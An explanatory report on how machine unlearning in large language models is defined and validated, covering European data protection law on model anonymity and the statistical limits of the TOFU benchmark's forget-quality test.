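# Validating Unlearning in Large Language Models: What Current Tests and Certificates Can Guarantee

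## What unlearning is and what a guarantee would have to say

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer carries the influence of chosen training data, or no longer has chosen knowledge. Several groups want this for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask companies to erase their personal data, sometimes under a legal right. Publishers object to the use of their books and articles, and safety researchers want to remove dangerous technical knowledge from models. Many methods exist, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 180 papers published since 2021. How to tell whether a method has worked is much less settled. A person who asks a company to unlearn their record has no obvious way to check that it has done so.

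A company might train a language model on three documents that contain a woman's home address: a customer record from an online shop, an article in a local newspaper and the minutes of a planning meeting. If she asks the company to delete the customer record and it agrees, the other two documents stay in the training data.

### How a record gets into a model, and why it stays there

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, software has the model predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text and shifts the weights slightly to make the actual token more probable. Each document shifts the same weights that earlier documents shifted. After training, the weights together may make the woman's street and house number the most probable continuation of her name, even though no single weight holds her address.

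Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how much text models store in this way. They trained several models from scratch, prompted each with the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 word for word. A model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 sequences, and one with 2.8 billion weights, trained on the same text, did so for 175,813. Much memorised text is mundane, and *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which ran the same check on another model, found software licences and other boilerplate in particular. Private records are probably not typical of what models memorise, but nobody can rule out in advance that a model will memorise one.

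Deleting the source file does not change the weights, because the company has already computed them from the file and stores them separately. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) gives an everyday example. A member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched Google for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". News about the show kept arriving on the owner's phone even after he deleted the search from his history, because the deletion did not change the estimate of his tastes that the recommendation system had already computed.

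Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that an engineer can find and delete a record in the training data, as in a database, but not in the model's weights. The dependable remedy is to delete the record from the training data and train a new model from scratch, which throws away all the computation that went into the old one. In Cao and Yang's 2015 tests, a detector of malicious JavaScript took over a day to retrain without one bad sample. A large language model costs vastly more to retrain, and many thousands of people may ask for their data to be removed. A company could collect requests and retrain once for the whole batch, as Bogen and colleagues note, but it might still have to retrain many times, and people's data would remain in the model in use while they waited.

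Researchers worked on unlearning before it had that name. More than two decades ago, Cauwenberghs and Poggio showed how to remove a training example from a support vector machine, an early type of classifier. Cao and Yang extended the idea to other learning algorithms by rewriting them so that the model depended on its data only through a few sums. To forget a sample, the operator subtracts its term from each sum and recomputes the model, which took less than a second for a JavaScript detector. Deep neural networks cannot easily be rewritten this way. *Teaching Machines to Unlearn* (2020), a cleverhans blog post by the designers of the SISA training scheme, considers what an organisation should do with its models when users withdraw their data. SISA divides the data among separate sub-models, so that a deletion requires retraining only the affected one. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning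 in LLMs*, judge such schemes impractical for models with billions of weights, and nobody can apply them to a model after ordinary training has finished. Researchers working on language models therefore turned to adjusting the finished model. In 2023, Jang and colleagues ran training in reverse on the unwanted text, and Eldan and Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter books by training a model on versions with generic replacements.

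### The retrained model as a yardstick

Definitions of successful unlearning usually start from a model that never saw the data to be removed. The full training set D has two parts. The forget set F is the data to be removed, here the customer record, and the retain set R is everything else, including the newspaper article and the minutes. The retrained reference is the model that the same training procedure produces from R alone.

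Training involves chance, since the starting weights are random. Two runs on identical data yield two different models, so it makes no sense to demand that the unlearned model match the retrained one number for number. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, give the standard formal version. Write Θ′ for the outcome of the unlearning procedure and Θ_R for the outcome of training on R. Unlearning is exact if, for every D and every F within it,

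distribution of Θ′ = distribution of Θ_R.

Exactness is a property of a procedure, so querying one finished model cannot establish it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that agreement on a finite set of prompts is not exact unlearning.

Approximate unlearning relaxes the equation to

Dist(Θ′, Θ_R) ≤ τ,

where Dist is some measure of distance between the two distributions and τ is a tolerance. The measure may compare weights, or it may compare behaviour, for instance the answers to prompts from a stated source. One common choice, written (ε, δ), limits how far the probability of any outcome may differ between the two. A good deal hangs on this choice. A model could stay within tolerance on questions in English and fall outside it in Korean. Many methods that carry the label "approximate" come with no proven τ at all.

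Suppression stops a model from stating information that a user can still recover from it. The company could train the model to refuse questions about the woman's address, or add a filter that removes street names from its output. The record's influence on the weights would remain. Bogen and colleagues think such methods arguably have nothing to do with unlearning, and liken them to alignment, the general training of models towards wanted behaviour. They also avoid the phrase "exact unlearning" because readers may take it to mean that a model has completely lost a piece of information, when it refers only to removing the influence of certain records.

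Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The guess is usually based on probability, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they were trained on. To examine an unlearned model, a tester scores the forget-set documents alongside similar documents from outside the training data, and calculates how well the score separates the two groups. *DUSK*, a benchmark for unlearning (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), compares the result with the separation that the retrained reference shows, rather than with zero separation, because the retrained model may also give forget-set text a high probability if retained documents contain the same facts. It very likely would in the woman's case. Liu and colleagues point to earlier work in which the seen and unseen texts came from different distributions, so a membership inference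 attack could score well just by distinguishing the sources.

### One word for three goals

The woman's request could mean three different things, and the literature uses "unlearning" for all of them.

| Goal | In the example | What fixes the target | Does retraining without the customer record achieve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the influence of particular records | The model is as it would be had the customer record never been in the data | A list of records | Yes, by definition |
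| Remove a fact wherever the model learned it | Nobody can get her address from the model | A statement of the fact, and a decision on how far it extends | No: the article and the minutes still contain the address |
| Remove a capability | The model cannot work out from scattered clues where private people live | A description of behaviour | No: the ability comes from a great many documents |

Jeung and colleagues measured the gap between the first two goals. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document has twelve others that appear only there. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an openly available model, on all five documents, and trained a second copy on only four as the retrained reference. They questioned both models and scored how far the answers overlapped with the correct ones, with 100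 as a perfect match. On facts unique to the missing document, the model trained on all five scored 83.8 and the reference scored 5.2. On facts that the other four documents also contained, they scored 98.6 and 98.3. Even after retraining without the document, the model kept almost all the facts that the other documents repeated.

The same experiment included nine approximate methods. Compared with the reference, they scored higher on the facts they should have removed (24.3 to 55.1) and lower on the shared facts (33.5 to 74.0). The experiment stopped each method when its score on facts unique to the retained documents fell below 70, and a different stopping rule would change these figures. Under the first goal, the loss of shared facts counts as damage, but it would count as progress if the aim were to remove those facts altogether.

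The company could delete the article and the minutes as well, but it would have to find them first. Liu and colleagues took the sequences their models had memorised, deleted every exact occurrence from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. For a random sample of these completed sequences, they searched the original data and in every case found near-duplicates that the exact match had missed. A much stricter filter, which deleted any passage sharing five consecutive tokens with a target, reduced the share to about 1%. The sequences the models could still complete were then increasingly ones that can be continued from the pattern alone, such as counting in Roman numerals. A street address can't be worked out from a pattern, but like the near-duplicates it may be written slightly differently in each document,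 so a filter can easily miss it.

Even a complete search for the documents that contain a piece of information may not be enough to remove it from a model. Bogen and colleagues note that a model that has learned from other phone numbers may still generate a particular number after every document containing it is deleted. They also describe a user who supplies some public details about a person, and a model that then uses patterns in data about similar people to produce a sensitive statement about that person's health.

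Unlearning a capability is harder to define, because there is often no list of records to delete. Researchers usually collect texts related to the target and treat them as the forget set, as Qiu and colleagues explain for people, books and abilities. Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient set of this kind can omit records that contributed. Sometimes a capability does come from a definite dataset. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning generated by another company's model, and must now unlearn it. Checking that the model fails on questions from that dataset would show little. If the data improved the model's mathematics in general, and the retrained reference lacks that improvement, then an unlearned model must lose it too.

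### How narrow should the word be?

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve "machine unlearning" for the first goal, removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with the retrained model as the standard. They sort other work that goes by the name into five broad, overlapping kinds. Some methods lower the probability of chosen outputs, and some scramble the model's internal representations so that its answers become unreliable. Others overwrite one fact with another, train the model to refuse, or leave the weights unchanged and filter inputs and outputs.

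They have no objection to any of this as engineering, but they question the evidence. A paper may give data deletion as its purpose and then report success because the model no longer reproduces the reference answers, even though a model that refused every question would get the same result. The reference model, retrained without the data, might well answer some of those questions partly right, so a score of zero can mean that the unlearned model has moved away from it.

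They also argue that facts and behaviours have no clear boundaries. A forget set is a list, so anyone who holds it can check whether a document is on it. But if the model must not give the woman's address, whether it may name her neighbourhood or the school across the street depends on a policy, and two careful developers could choose different ones.

The case for the wider use rests on what people want from unlearning. The woman wants strangers not to find her house, and presumably cares little whether the weights match those of a hypothetical model. The retrained reference is a poor standard for her purpose because it may recite her address from the newspaper or, with less evidence, make up a wrong one. Yoon and colleagues raise these objections themselves and reply that keeping an address secret regardless of its source is a legitimate but different aim.

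Retraining a large language model is also generally infeasible in practice, and outside auditors cannot access proprietary training data. Qiu and colleagues therefore restate the goal without a reference model, requiring that the unlearned model no longer memorise content from the forget set and that it preserve all other content. Many evaluations use this formulation, but it doesn't make clear whether the model should forget the address, which appears in both the forget set and the retained documents.

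The narrower definition is better for judging evidence because it gives a claim something specific to be checked against. That does not mean the first goal matters most. Yoon and colleagues would accept keeping "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as data unlearning and behaviour unlearning, as long as each qualifier has its own baseline and evidence. This compromise seems more realistic, given how widely researchers already use the word.

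### Four questions for any validation method

An unlearning claim might be that the model did not state the address in reply to 200 questions, or that the model is statistically close to one trained without the customer record. Neither claim implies the other. Xu and colleagues say testers should set limits before judging success on the target's remaining influence, the abilities the model must keep, and the change in unrelated behaviour. They treat a claim as unsupported if a required test is missing. They also ask which system the claim covers. A chatbot may hold the address in a search index or in its saved memory of past conversations, and changing the model's weights does not alter either.

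*What access does the method need, and whose honesty does it rely on?* Some tests require only prompt access. Others require the weights, the training data or a retrained reference model, which usually only the developer can supply. Cao and Yang assumed that users would trust the provider because providers have strong incentives to comply, though they allowed for other arrangements. A regulator may not want to make that assumption, particularly where the provider saves money by doing less. Anyone who must rely on the developer to say which records were in the forget set can verify only part of the claim.

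A guarantee should state how much work validation takes as the number of models and unlearning requests grows. Anyone who can retrain a reference model without the data could simply deploy that model. Comparison with a retrained reference therefore makes most sense in research, where one small reference can be used to judge many methods. When full retraining is infeasible, Yoon and colleagues suggest a stated substitute, such as a version of the model saved before it was trained on the data, or a retraining study at smaller scale. A company with several models in service and a steady flow of requests needs either a check for each combination of model and request or a reason why one check covers many.

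*Which attacker does it cover?* The easiest attacker to stop is one who types in the woman's name and asks where she lives. A more determined user may rephrase the question, ask it in another language or supply half of the address. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model a little further, and Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which such training, or just storing the weights at lower numerical precision, brought back knowledge that had seemed gone. An attacker who uses membership inference may already have the address and want to confirm that the woman was a customer of the shop. The newspaper article and the minutes would not help with that, so removing the one record she asked about is the protection she needs against this attacker.

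## What European data protection law asks of a trained model

If the woman whose address is in the customer record lives in the European Union, she can base her request on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The GDPR covers personal data, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. Here, that is the company that trained the model. The GDPR does not mention language models, so authorities and courts have to decide how duties suited to files and databases apply to a model's weights.

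### A right, a deadline and a burden of proof

Under Article 17, a person can require a controller to erase her personal data "without undue delay" if one of several grounds applies. For instance, the controller may no longer need the data, may have used it unlawfully, or may have relied on consent that she has since withdrawn. The exceptions include one for freedom of expression, which a newspaper could probably invoke to keep an article online. An AI company might find it harder to justify keeping its training copy of the article under the same exception.

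The right covers information about her in any document, so she could ask the company to erase her address from its copies of the article and the minutes as well as from the customer record. The forget set would then be everything in the training data that concerns her, and someone would have to decide what that includes. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a company to remove their pictures from the training data of an image generator. The company could delete only the pictures that show that person alone, or family photographs too, or every photograph with the person somewhere in the background.

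Under Article 12(3), the controller must tell her what action it has taken within one month of receiving the request, and it can take two further months if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary. Formally, this limit applies only to the reply. Article 17 requires the erasure itself "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. A company that retrains its model once a year could delete the customer record from its files, answer her on time and still run a model shaped by that record for many months.

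Article 5(2) requires the controller to comply with the principles of data protection and to be able to demonstrate that it does. This puts the burden of proof in validation on the company, so the woman does not have to prove what is in weights she cannot inspect.

It is less clear whether Article 17 applies to the weights. Bogen and colleagues describe the question as still under debate, although machine-learning researchers often assume that the article covers the trained model as well as the training data. Bogen and colleagues regard erasing a whole model at one person's request as an extreme reading, since the model also depends on the data of thousands of other people. The answer depends largely on whether the model itself contains her personal data. If it does not, she may be able to demand only that the company delete her data from its files and keep her address out of the chatbot's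 answers.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concludes that such a model is not always anonymous, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters in a mathematical form from which somebody can recover them. National authorities therefore have to judge each model on its own facts. A few models can never count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to mimic their voice.

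For any other model, two likelihoods must be insignificant for any person whose data went into the training. One is the likelihood that somebody extracts personal data about that person directly from the model. The other is the likelihood that somebody obtains such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. In the style of the definitions of unlearning, the condition might read:

P(attacker *a* obtains personal data about person *i* from the model) ≤ τ, for every *i* and every *a* with reasonably likely means.

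This condition does not involve a comparison with the retrained model, which could itself fail by outputting the woman's address from the newspaper article. An approximately unlearned model could pass even if it were nothing like the retrained one, provided nobody could extract personal data from it.

The EDPB gives no value for τ. It takes the word "insignificant" from rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, which asked whether identifying someone would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Because the test applies to "any data subject", a company that reports only an average over its users' questions, or over everyone in the training data, has not addressed it. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions in a day, ten of them ask where the woman lives, and it gives her address every time. The leakage rate is 0.001% across all its answers but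 100% across the questions about her address.

The opinion also leaves the attackers unspecified. Authorities must consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the company or anyone else, in light of objective factors. These include how unusual and precise the training records are, who has access to the model, what other information a person could bring to the task and what it would cost to get, and how the available technology is developing. The factors outline a threat model, but the authority must supply the details. In the woman's case, the attackers might include a former partner who knows her full name and town, has an ordinary account and can spend a weekend trying.

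Testing should also account for somebody who holds the weights. The EDPB tells authorities to consider direct access to the model and its unintended disclosure, even where the company has taken measures to make queries safer. A company that offers only a chatbot would therefore need some evidence about what a thief could do with a stolen copy. An authority may ask for less testing of a model that only employees can use than of one that anyone can download.

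### What the company must show and what an authority can order

The EDPB lists things for authorities to examine, none of them conclusive. The first concern design: how the developer chose its sources, whether it filtered out personal data before training, and whether it used a method such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit what the model can learn from any one record. Authorities can also examine filters on the model's output, though the EDPB notes that these may do nothing to prevent extraction by someone with direct access to the model.

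The developer might also test whether an outsider can carry out membership inference, infer a person's attributes, make the model recite its training text or reconstruct records from the model. Authorities should look at the scope, frequency, quantity and quality of these tests. A good result against widely known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. A company that has asked for the woman's address in 200 ways in English therefore has evidence about those 200 questions, and would need a further argument to cover attacks it hasn't tried.

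The company's file should contain the threat model behind its safeguards, the measures it took for each source of data, and reports of who tested the model, when, how and with what results. It may also include the ratio of training data to parameters and metrics for how likely re-identification is. If an authority cannot confirm from this material that the company took effective steps to make the model anonymous, it can find a breach of Article 5(2). A company with poor records could therefore be found in breach even if nobody has ever extracted an address from its model.

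An authority that finds an infringement can fine the company, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or order it to erase the part of the dataset that it used unlawfully. Where that is not possible, the authority may order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. Erasing part of the dataset would not change the model's weights, which is presumably why the EDPB also mentions retraining as a way for the company to remedy the infringement. When choosing a remedy, authorities may weigh the risk to people, the gravity of the infringement, the volume of data, and what is technically and financially feasible, although Article 17 contains no general exception for expensive erasure.

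On these criteria, a company's delay in removing one lawful customer record would hardly justify destroying a large model, but training the model on a stolen medical database might. The EDPB also expects other businesses that use such a model to check where it came from, for instance whether the data came from a breach or whether an authority or court has already found an infringement.

The opinion mentions unlearning as an extra safeguard. A company may rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis for using personal data without consent, if people's own interests do not override that interest. The company can strengthen its case by letting people report that the model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the problem, so that it can try unlearning techniques. This would allow a fairly clear test, in which the woman supplies a prompt and the company runs it many times before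 and after the change. But she has to find the prompt first, and success on her wording is weak evidence of success on other wordings.

| Legal phrase | What a tester could measure | What the law fixes |
|---|---|---|
| "Without undue delay", with a reply within one month | Days from the request to the reply, and to the change in the model in use | One month for the reply, or three in complex cases; no number for the change |
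| "Insignificant" likelihood of extraction | Share of attempts in which an attacker with the weights recovers a given person's data | No rate |
| "Insignificant" likelihood of disclosure through queries | Share of replies that disclose a given person's data | No rate, and no number of queries |
| "Means reasonably likely to be used" | Success of an attacker with a stated budget, skill, access and prior knowledge | Factors to weigh, but no budget |
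| "Able to demonstrate" compliance | A dated record of tests, testers, methods and results | The duty itself, but no pass mark |
| "Appropriate, necessary and proportionate" orders | Cost of retraining, number of people affected, severity of harm | Factors to weigh, but no threshold |

### Hamburg's answer: nothing in the model to erase

Five months before the board's opinion, the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, a German state authority, published a very different view. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) argues that language models store no personal data.

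The first part of the argument concerns tokens, the fragments into which a model's software splits text. The name "Mia Müller", for example, becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", each of which also occurs in other words. The weights record only how fragments tend to follow one another, such as that "ller" often comes after "Mü". In the Commissioner's view, neither the fragments nor the relations between them point to a particular person or to something connected with that person, unlike the internet addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers that the Court of Justice has treated as personal data. The weights also differ from an encrypted file, because no key exists that would restore the full training text.

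The second part concerns effort. The Hamburg Commissioner accepts that attackers have made models reproduce training data, but doubts that this counts in law, because the courts consider only lawful means of identification that do not take disproportionate effort. Attackers need expertise, as well as the original training data to tell a memorised record from an invented one. One research team put the cost of its attack at about 200 dollars, but the Commissioner replies that this covered only the queries, not the team's expertise, its time or the comparison with nine terabytes of text. Breaking through a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

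If this is right, storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, and the rights of access, correction and erasure apply only to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The woman could insist that the chatbot stop giving out her address, but she could not require any change to the weights. A business could also lawfully use a model that its developer had trained unlawfully. Denmark's data protection authority had taken a similar position in 2023, when it compared models to statistical reports.

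The argument from tokens is weak because what matters is whether the model as a whole can produce the woman's address. No single token contains it, but no single letter in a text file does either. The models that Liu and colleagues trained completed more than 150,000 passages word for word. The EDPB points out that information, particularly in a model, can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection.

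The objection about effort is more serious, because the EDPB applies the same legal test of means reasonably likely to be used. But the Commissioner treats the answer as settled for language models in general, while the EDPB leaves it to the evidence in each case and adds that users sometimes obtain personal data by accident, without any attack. The point about checking against the training data is also weaker than it seems, because although researchers need that data to prove memorisation, a man looking for the woman's house can check the address by going there.

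The two bodies also treat membership inference differently. The Hamburg Commissioner sets such attacks aside because they show only how likely it is that a record was used in training, not that the model stores it. That likelihood is what matters to someone who wants to hide that she was ever the shop's customer. The EDPB includes membership inference among the attacks a developer may need to test the model against.

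The EDPB agrees that if a model really is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation and unlawful training should not affect its later use. But a company cannot establish anonymity merely by asserting it. Lawyers at the Swiss firm VISCHER (2024) took an intermediate position. They argued that the prompt is what identifies a person, so one must assess for each application how likely somebody is to enter such a prompt. On this view, the same weights might contain personal data in a tool for looking people up and none in a tool that corrects spelling.

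### The position in late 2026

Germany's federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. It opened a consultation on how developers should handle such data, with the board's opinion as part of the background. California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's Consumer Privacy Act to clarify that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. Businesses there have 45 days to respond to a deletion request, extendable to 90. The statute does not specify how often, or under what prompting, a system must output the information to count as capable of doing so.

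In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which are to replace guidance from 2014. The draft is open for comment until 30 October (Chatzitheodorou, *It's all 'relative'*, 2026). The guidelines apply to data in general and still do not require zero risk. The likelihood of identification must be "insignificant in reality", and the board expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper (Mondaq, *EDPB Guidelines On Anonymisation*, 2026). A finding of anonymity could therefore become outdated, and a company that tested its model in 2024 would have to ask whether attackers in 2026 could do better.

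The draft also sets out three criteria, which Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping, and Blockchain* (2026) summarises. The data must not contain a combination of values unique to one individual. Nobody should be able to link a person's record to another record about them in a different dataset, or draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data. Data that meet all three criteria may count as anonymous, and anything else needs further assessment. Language models are built to draw inferences, so few are likely to pass outright. The board said in 2024 that most models would need a thorough evaluation.

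A larger change is that anonymity now depends on who holds the data. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data need not be personal data for every recipient, since some have no realistic way of identifying anyone. The draft builds on that ruling. Applied to language models, the ruling might mean that a model contains personal data for its developer, who has the weights and the training files, but not for a business that can only send it prompts. However, a firm that handles data on a controller's instructions inherits the controller's position, according to Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026). A cloud company that only stored the weights for the developer could not call them anonymous just because it could not identify anyone itself. For validation, this means that anyone claiming a model is anonymous would have to say for whom.

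In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, reportedly dropped the change from its version. Mondaq reported that negotiators had not settled the matter as of July 2026.

Another draft from the same month, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), recommends that companies define precisely what they collect, exclude websites that typically hold certain kinds of personal data, and filter or replace such data before training. Data that never enter the training set need no unlearning. The EDPB's 2024 opinion also suggested a waiting period between collection and training, during which people could exercise their rights. That would be the best time for the woman to request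 deletion, because the company could delete her record as it would from any other database.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs as separate aims

Bogen and colleagues argue that much confusion about unlearning and the law comes from treating removal and suppression as two ways to achieve the same goal. If the woman's complaint is that the company used her customer record without consent, an output filter does not address it. The company has to remove the record from the training data and, if the remedy extends to the model, train a new one. The new model's ability to infer things about her may not matter if it does so from data the company was entitled to use.

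Her complaint may instead be that strangers can find her house. Removing one record doesn't ensure that they can't, so suppression addresses this complaint more closely. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice required Google to keep certain links out of the results that users in the EU see when they search for a person's name. Google did not have to delete the underlying information, but its measures had to prevent users from reaching the links, or at least "seriously discourage" them. Bogen and colleagues expect authorities to judge suppression in AI systems by a similar standard of reasonable effort, and to ask how hard it is for testers to extract the information after the company has acted.

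The two aims can also conflict. A filter that stops a chatbot from printing the woman's address has to recognise it, so the company may need to keep another copy of the address on a list, even though she asked for it to be erased.

Orders in the United States to delete models fit the removal side of this argument. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photographs. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. Its purpose is to deprive a company of what it gained from data it should not have used, so it would make no sense to accept a filter instead. Disgorgement is also much easier to verify than unlearning, because an inspector only has to establish that no copies of the model remain.

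A recent Indian case concerns suppression. On 29 May 2026 the Delhi High Court held, in *Laksh Singh Yadav versus Union of India*, that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. People can seek to have their details removed or masked in online court records where continued access does disproportionate harm. The judgment covers only those records, and so far only lawyers' commentary has addressed extending it to AI models. Several people interviewed in *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) thought companies should focus on keeping the information out of a model's answers, because they considered complete removal infeasible at present.

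European law fits the distinction between removal and suppression less neatly. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a review of unlearning methods, suggests that data protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. But in the Google ruling, suppression satisfied data protection law. The EDPB's 2024 opinion accepts a role for both. When it discusses legitimate interest, it lists output filters alongside training techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", and either may help a company justify its use of a model. When it discusses anonymity, a filter can help only by making disclosure through queries less likely, because it does not affect extraction from the weights.

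Removal does not secure anonymity either, because the model would still contain personal data about thousands of other people. The test for anonymity is whether anyone can obtain the data, regardless of what the company did to prevent it. Bogen and colleagues are right that removal and suppression address different complaints, but European law also contains this third requirement. Meeting it may take both methods, and neither is certain to be enough.

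The Google ruling may also not carry over fully to chatbots. A search engine can remove a link from the results for a person's name and then check that it has gone. A chatbot composes new text for each question, and a user can reach the same address by asking about the street, the shop or the planning dispute. Showing that a chatbot meets the "seriously discourage" standard would require a much broader set of tests, and probably a decision about how persistent a user the company must plan for.

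The experts Mishra interviewed expected enforcement to be the hardest part. A regulator may struggle to find out whether a model was trained on someone's data, let alone whether the company has carried out an erasure request. One of the lawyers wanted companies to keep compliance records that an auditor can check. These would show which files the company deleted and which filters it installed, but an auditor would still need to test the model to know whether it can output the woman's address.

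## The TOFU benchmark and the models that passed it but still leaked

To test whether a model has forgotten something, an auditor needs to know what it learned, from which documents, and how it would behave without them. An outsider usually knows none of this about a commercial chatbot. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by inventing the facts. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs about each, and fine-tuned two openly available models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 pairs. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models.

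In a trial run, GPT-4 gave most of the invented authors birth dates in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words such as "echoes" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues therefore chose details such as each author's birthplace, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took title words from a dataset of real books. To check what the models had learned, they used ROUGE, a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before fine-tuning and 0.98 afterwards. The 0.36 probably comes from words that a question and its answer share, such as the author's name, since the model had not yet been trained on these invented people.

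TOFU has three forget sets, with 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors, which is 2, 10 and 20 authors and 40, 200 and 400 questions. The retrained reference is the same starting model fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, which takes little compute because it doesn't repeat the original training. Each fact has a single source, so removing the records removes the facts, which is not true of the woman's address. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article.

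### From the truth ratio to the p-value

A model can stop giving the right answer and still consider it more probable than the wrong ones. TOFU's main score, forget quality, therefore starts from probabilities. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers in a similar form. One question asks for an author's genre, where the correct answer is historical fiction and a wrong one is romance. The truth ratio is

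R = (average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length)) / P(paraphrased correct answer | question)^(1/length).

The exponent 1/length, where length is the number of tokens, keeps long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long. The correct answer is paraphrased because fine-tuning makes the exact training wording especially probable. If the model gives the correct answer an adjusted probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.3 on average, R is 0.5. If the model doesn't distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones, R is near 1.

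The tester calculates R for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained reference. With the 1% forget set this gives two lists of 40 ratios. Write F_U(x) for the share of the unlearned model's ratios that are no larger than x, and F_R(x) for the same share in the reference. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes the largest vertical gap between these two curves,

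D = max over x of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|,

and converts it into a p-value, the probability that two samples from one and the same distribution would lie at least this far apart. Rearranging the formula that Maini and colleagues give, for n questions in each sample, yields approximately

p = 2 exp(−nD²).

Forget quality is this p-value. By convention, a value below 0.05 means the two models differ detectably, and the unlearned model fails. Anything higher counts as a pass.

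### What a pass can support

Suppose the largest gap between the curves, D, is 0.2. With a forget set of 40 questions, nD² is 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 and p is 2 × e^(−1.6), or about 0.4, so the model passes easily. With 400 questions and the same gap, nD² is 16 and p is about 0.0000002, so the model fails by a wide margin.

| Forget set | Questions | p-value for a gap of 0.2 | Gap at which p falls to 0.05 |
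|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

A high p-value therefore means only that the test detected no difference, possibly because there were too few questions to reveal one. Maini and colleagues describe forget quality as a measure of confidence that the two distributions are the same, which claims too much. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) notes that a test of this kind can show that two distributions differ but can never establish that they match. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that two models differ by at least some chosen margin, and the models pass only if the data rule that out, so a small sample makes passing harder. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) applies such a test to image classifiers, with a margin of five percentage points,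 and notes that unlearning researchers have apparently not used one before to support claims of equivalence.

Even with a larger forget set, TOFU can miss a leak about one person, because forget quality pools the results for everyone in the set. Suppose a model has forgotten 19 of the 20 authors in the 10% set perfectly but remembers the last one in full. Only 20 of its 400 ratios differ from the reference, so the gap is at most 0.05 and the p-value is about 0.7. The model would pass TOFU while leaking everything about that author, whereas the European Data Protection Board's test of anonymity applies to each person separately.

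The curves also don't show which ratio belongs to which question. The unlearned model and the reference could each favour the right answer on ten questions where the other does not, and their curves might still coincide. TOFU also compares one unlearned model with one retrained model, although the formal definitions concern the whole range of models that each procedure could produce, as Maini and colleagues acknowledge. The guidelines of a 2023 unlearning competition called for more than 500 copies of a model, which is infeasible with large language models.

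A model can also fail the test without leaking anything. Maini and colleagues compared the reference models with the original Llama-2-7B, which had never seen any of TOFU's fictional authors and so had nothing to leak. It passed with 40 questions (p = 0.165) but failed with 200 (p = 0.03) and 400 (p = 0.003). The reference models had at least learned the style of TOFU's answers from the authors they were trained on, and the test was probably detecting that difference in the larger samples.

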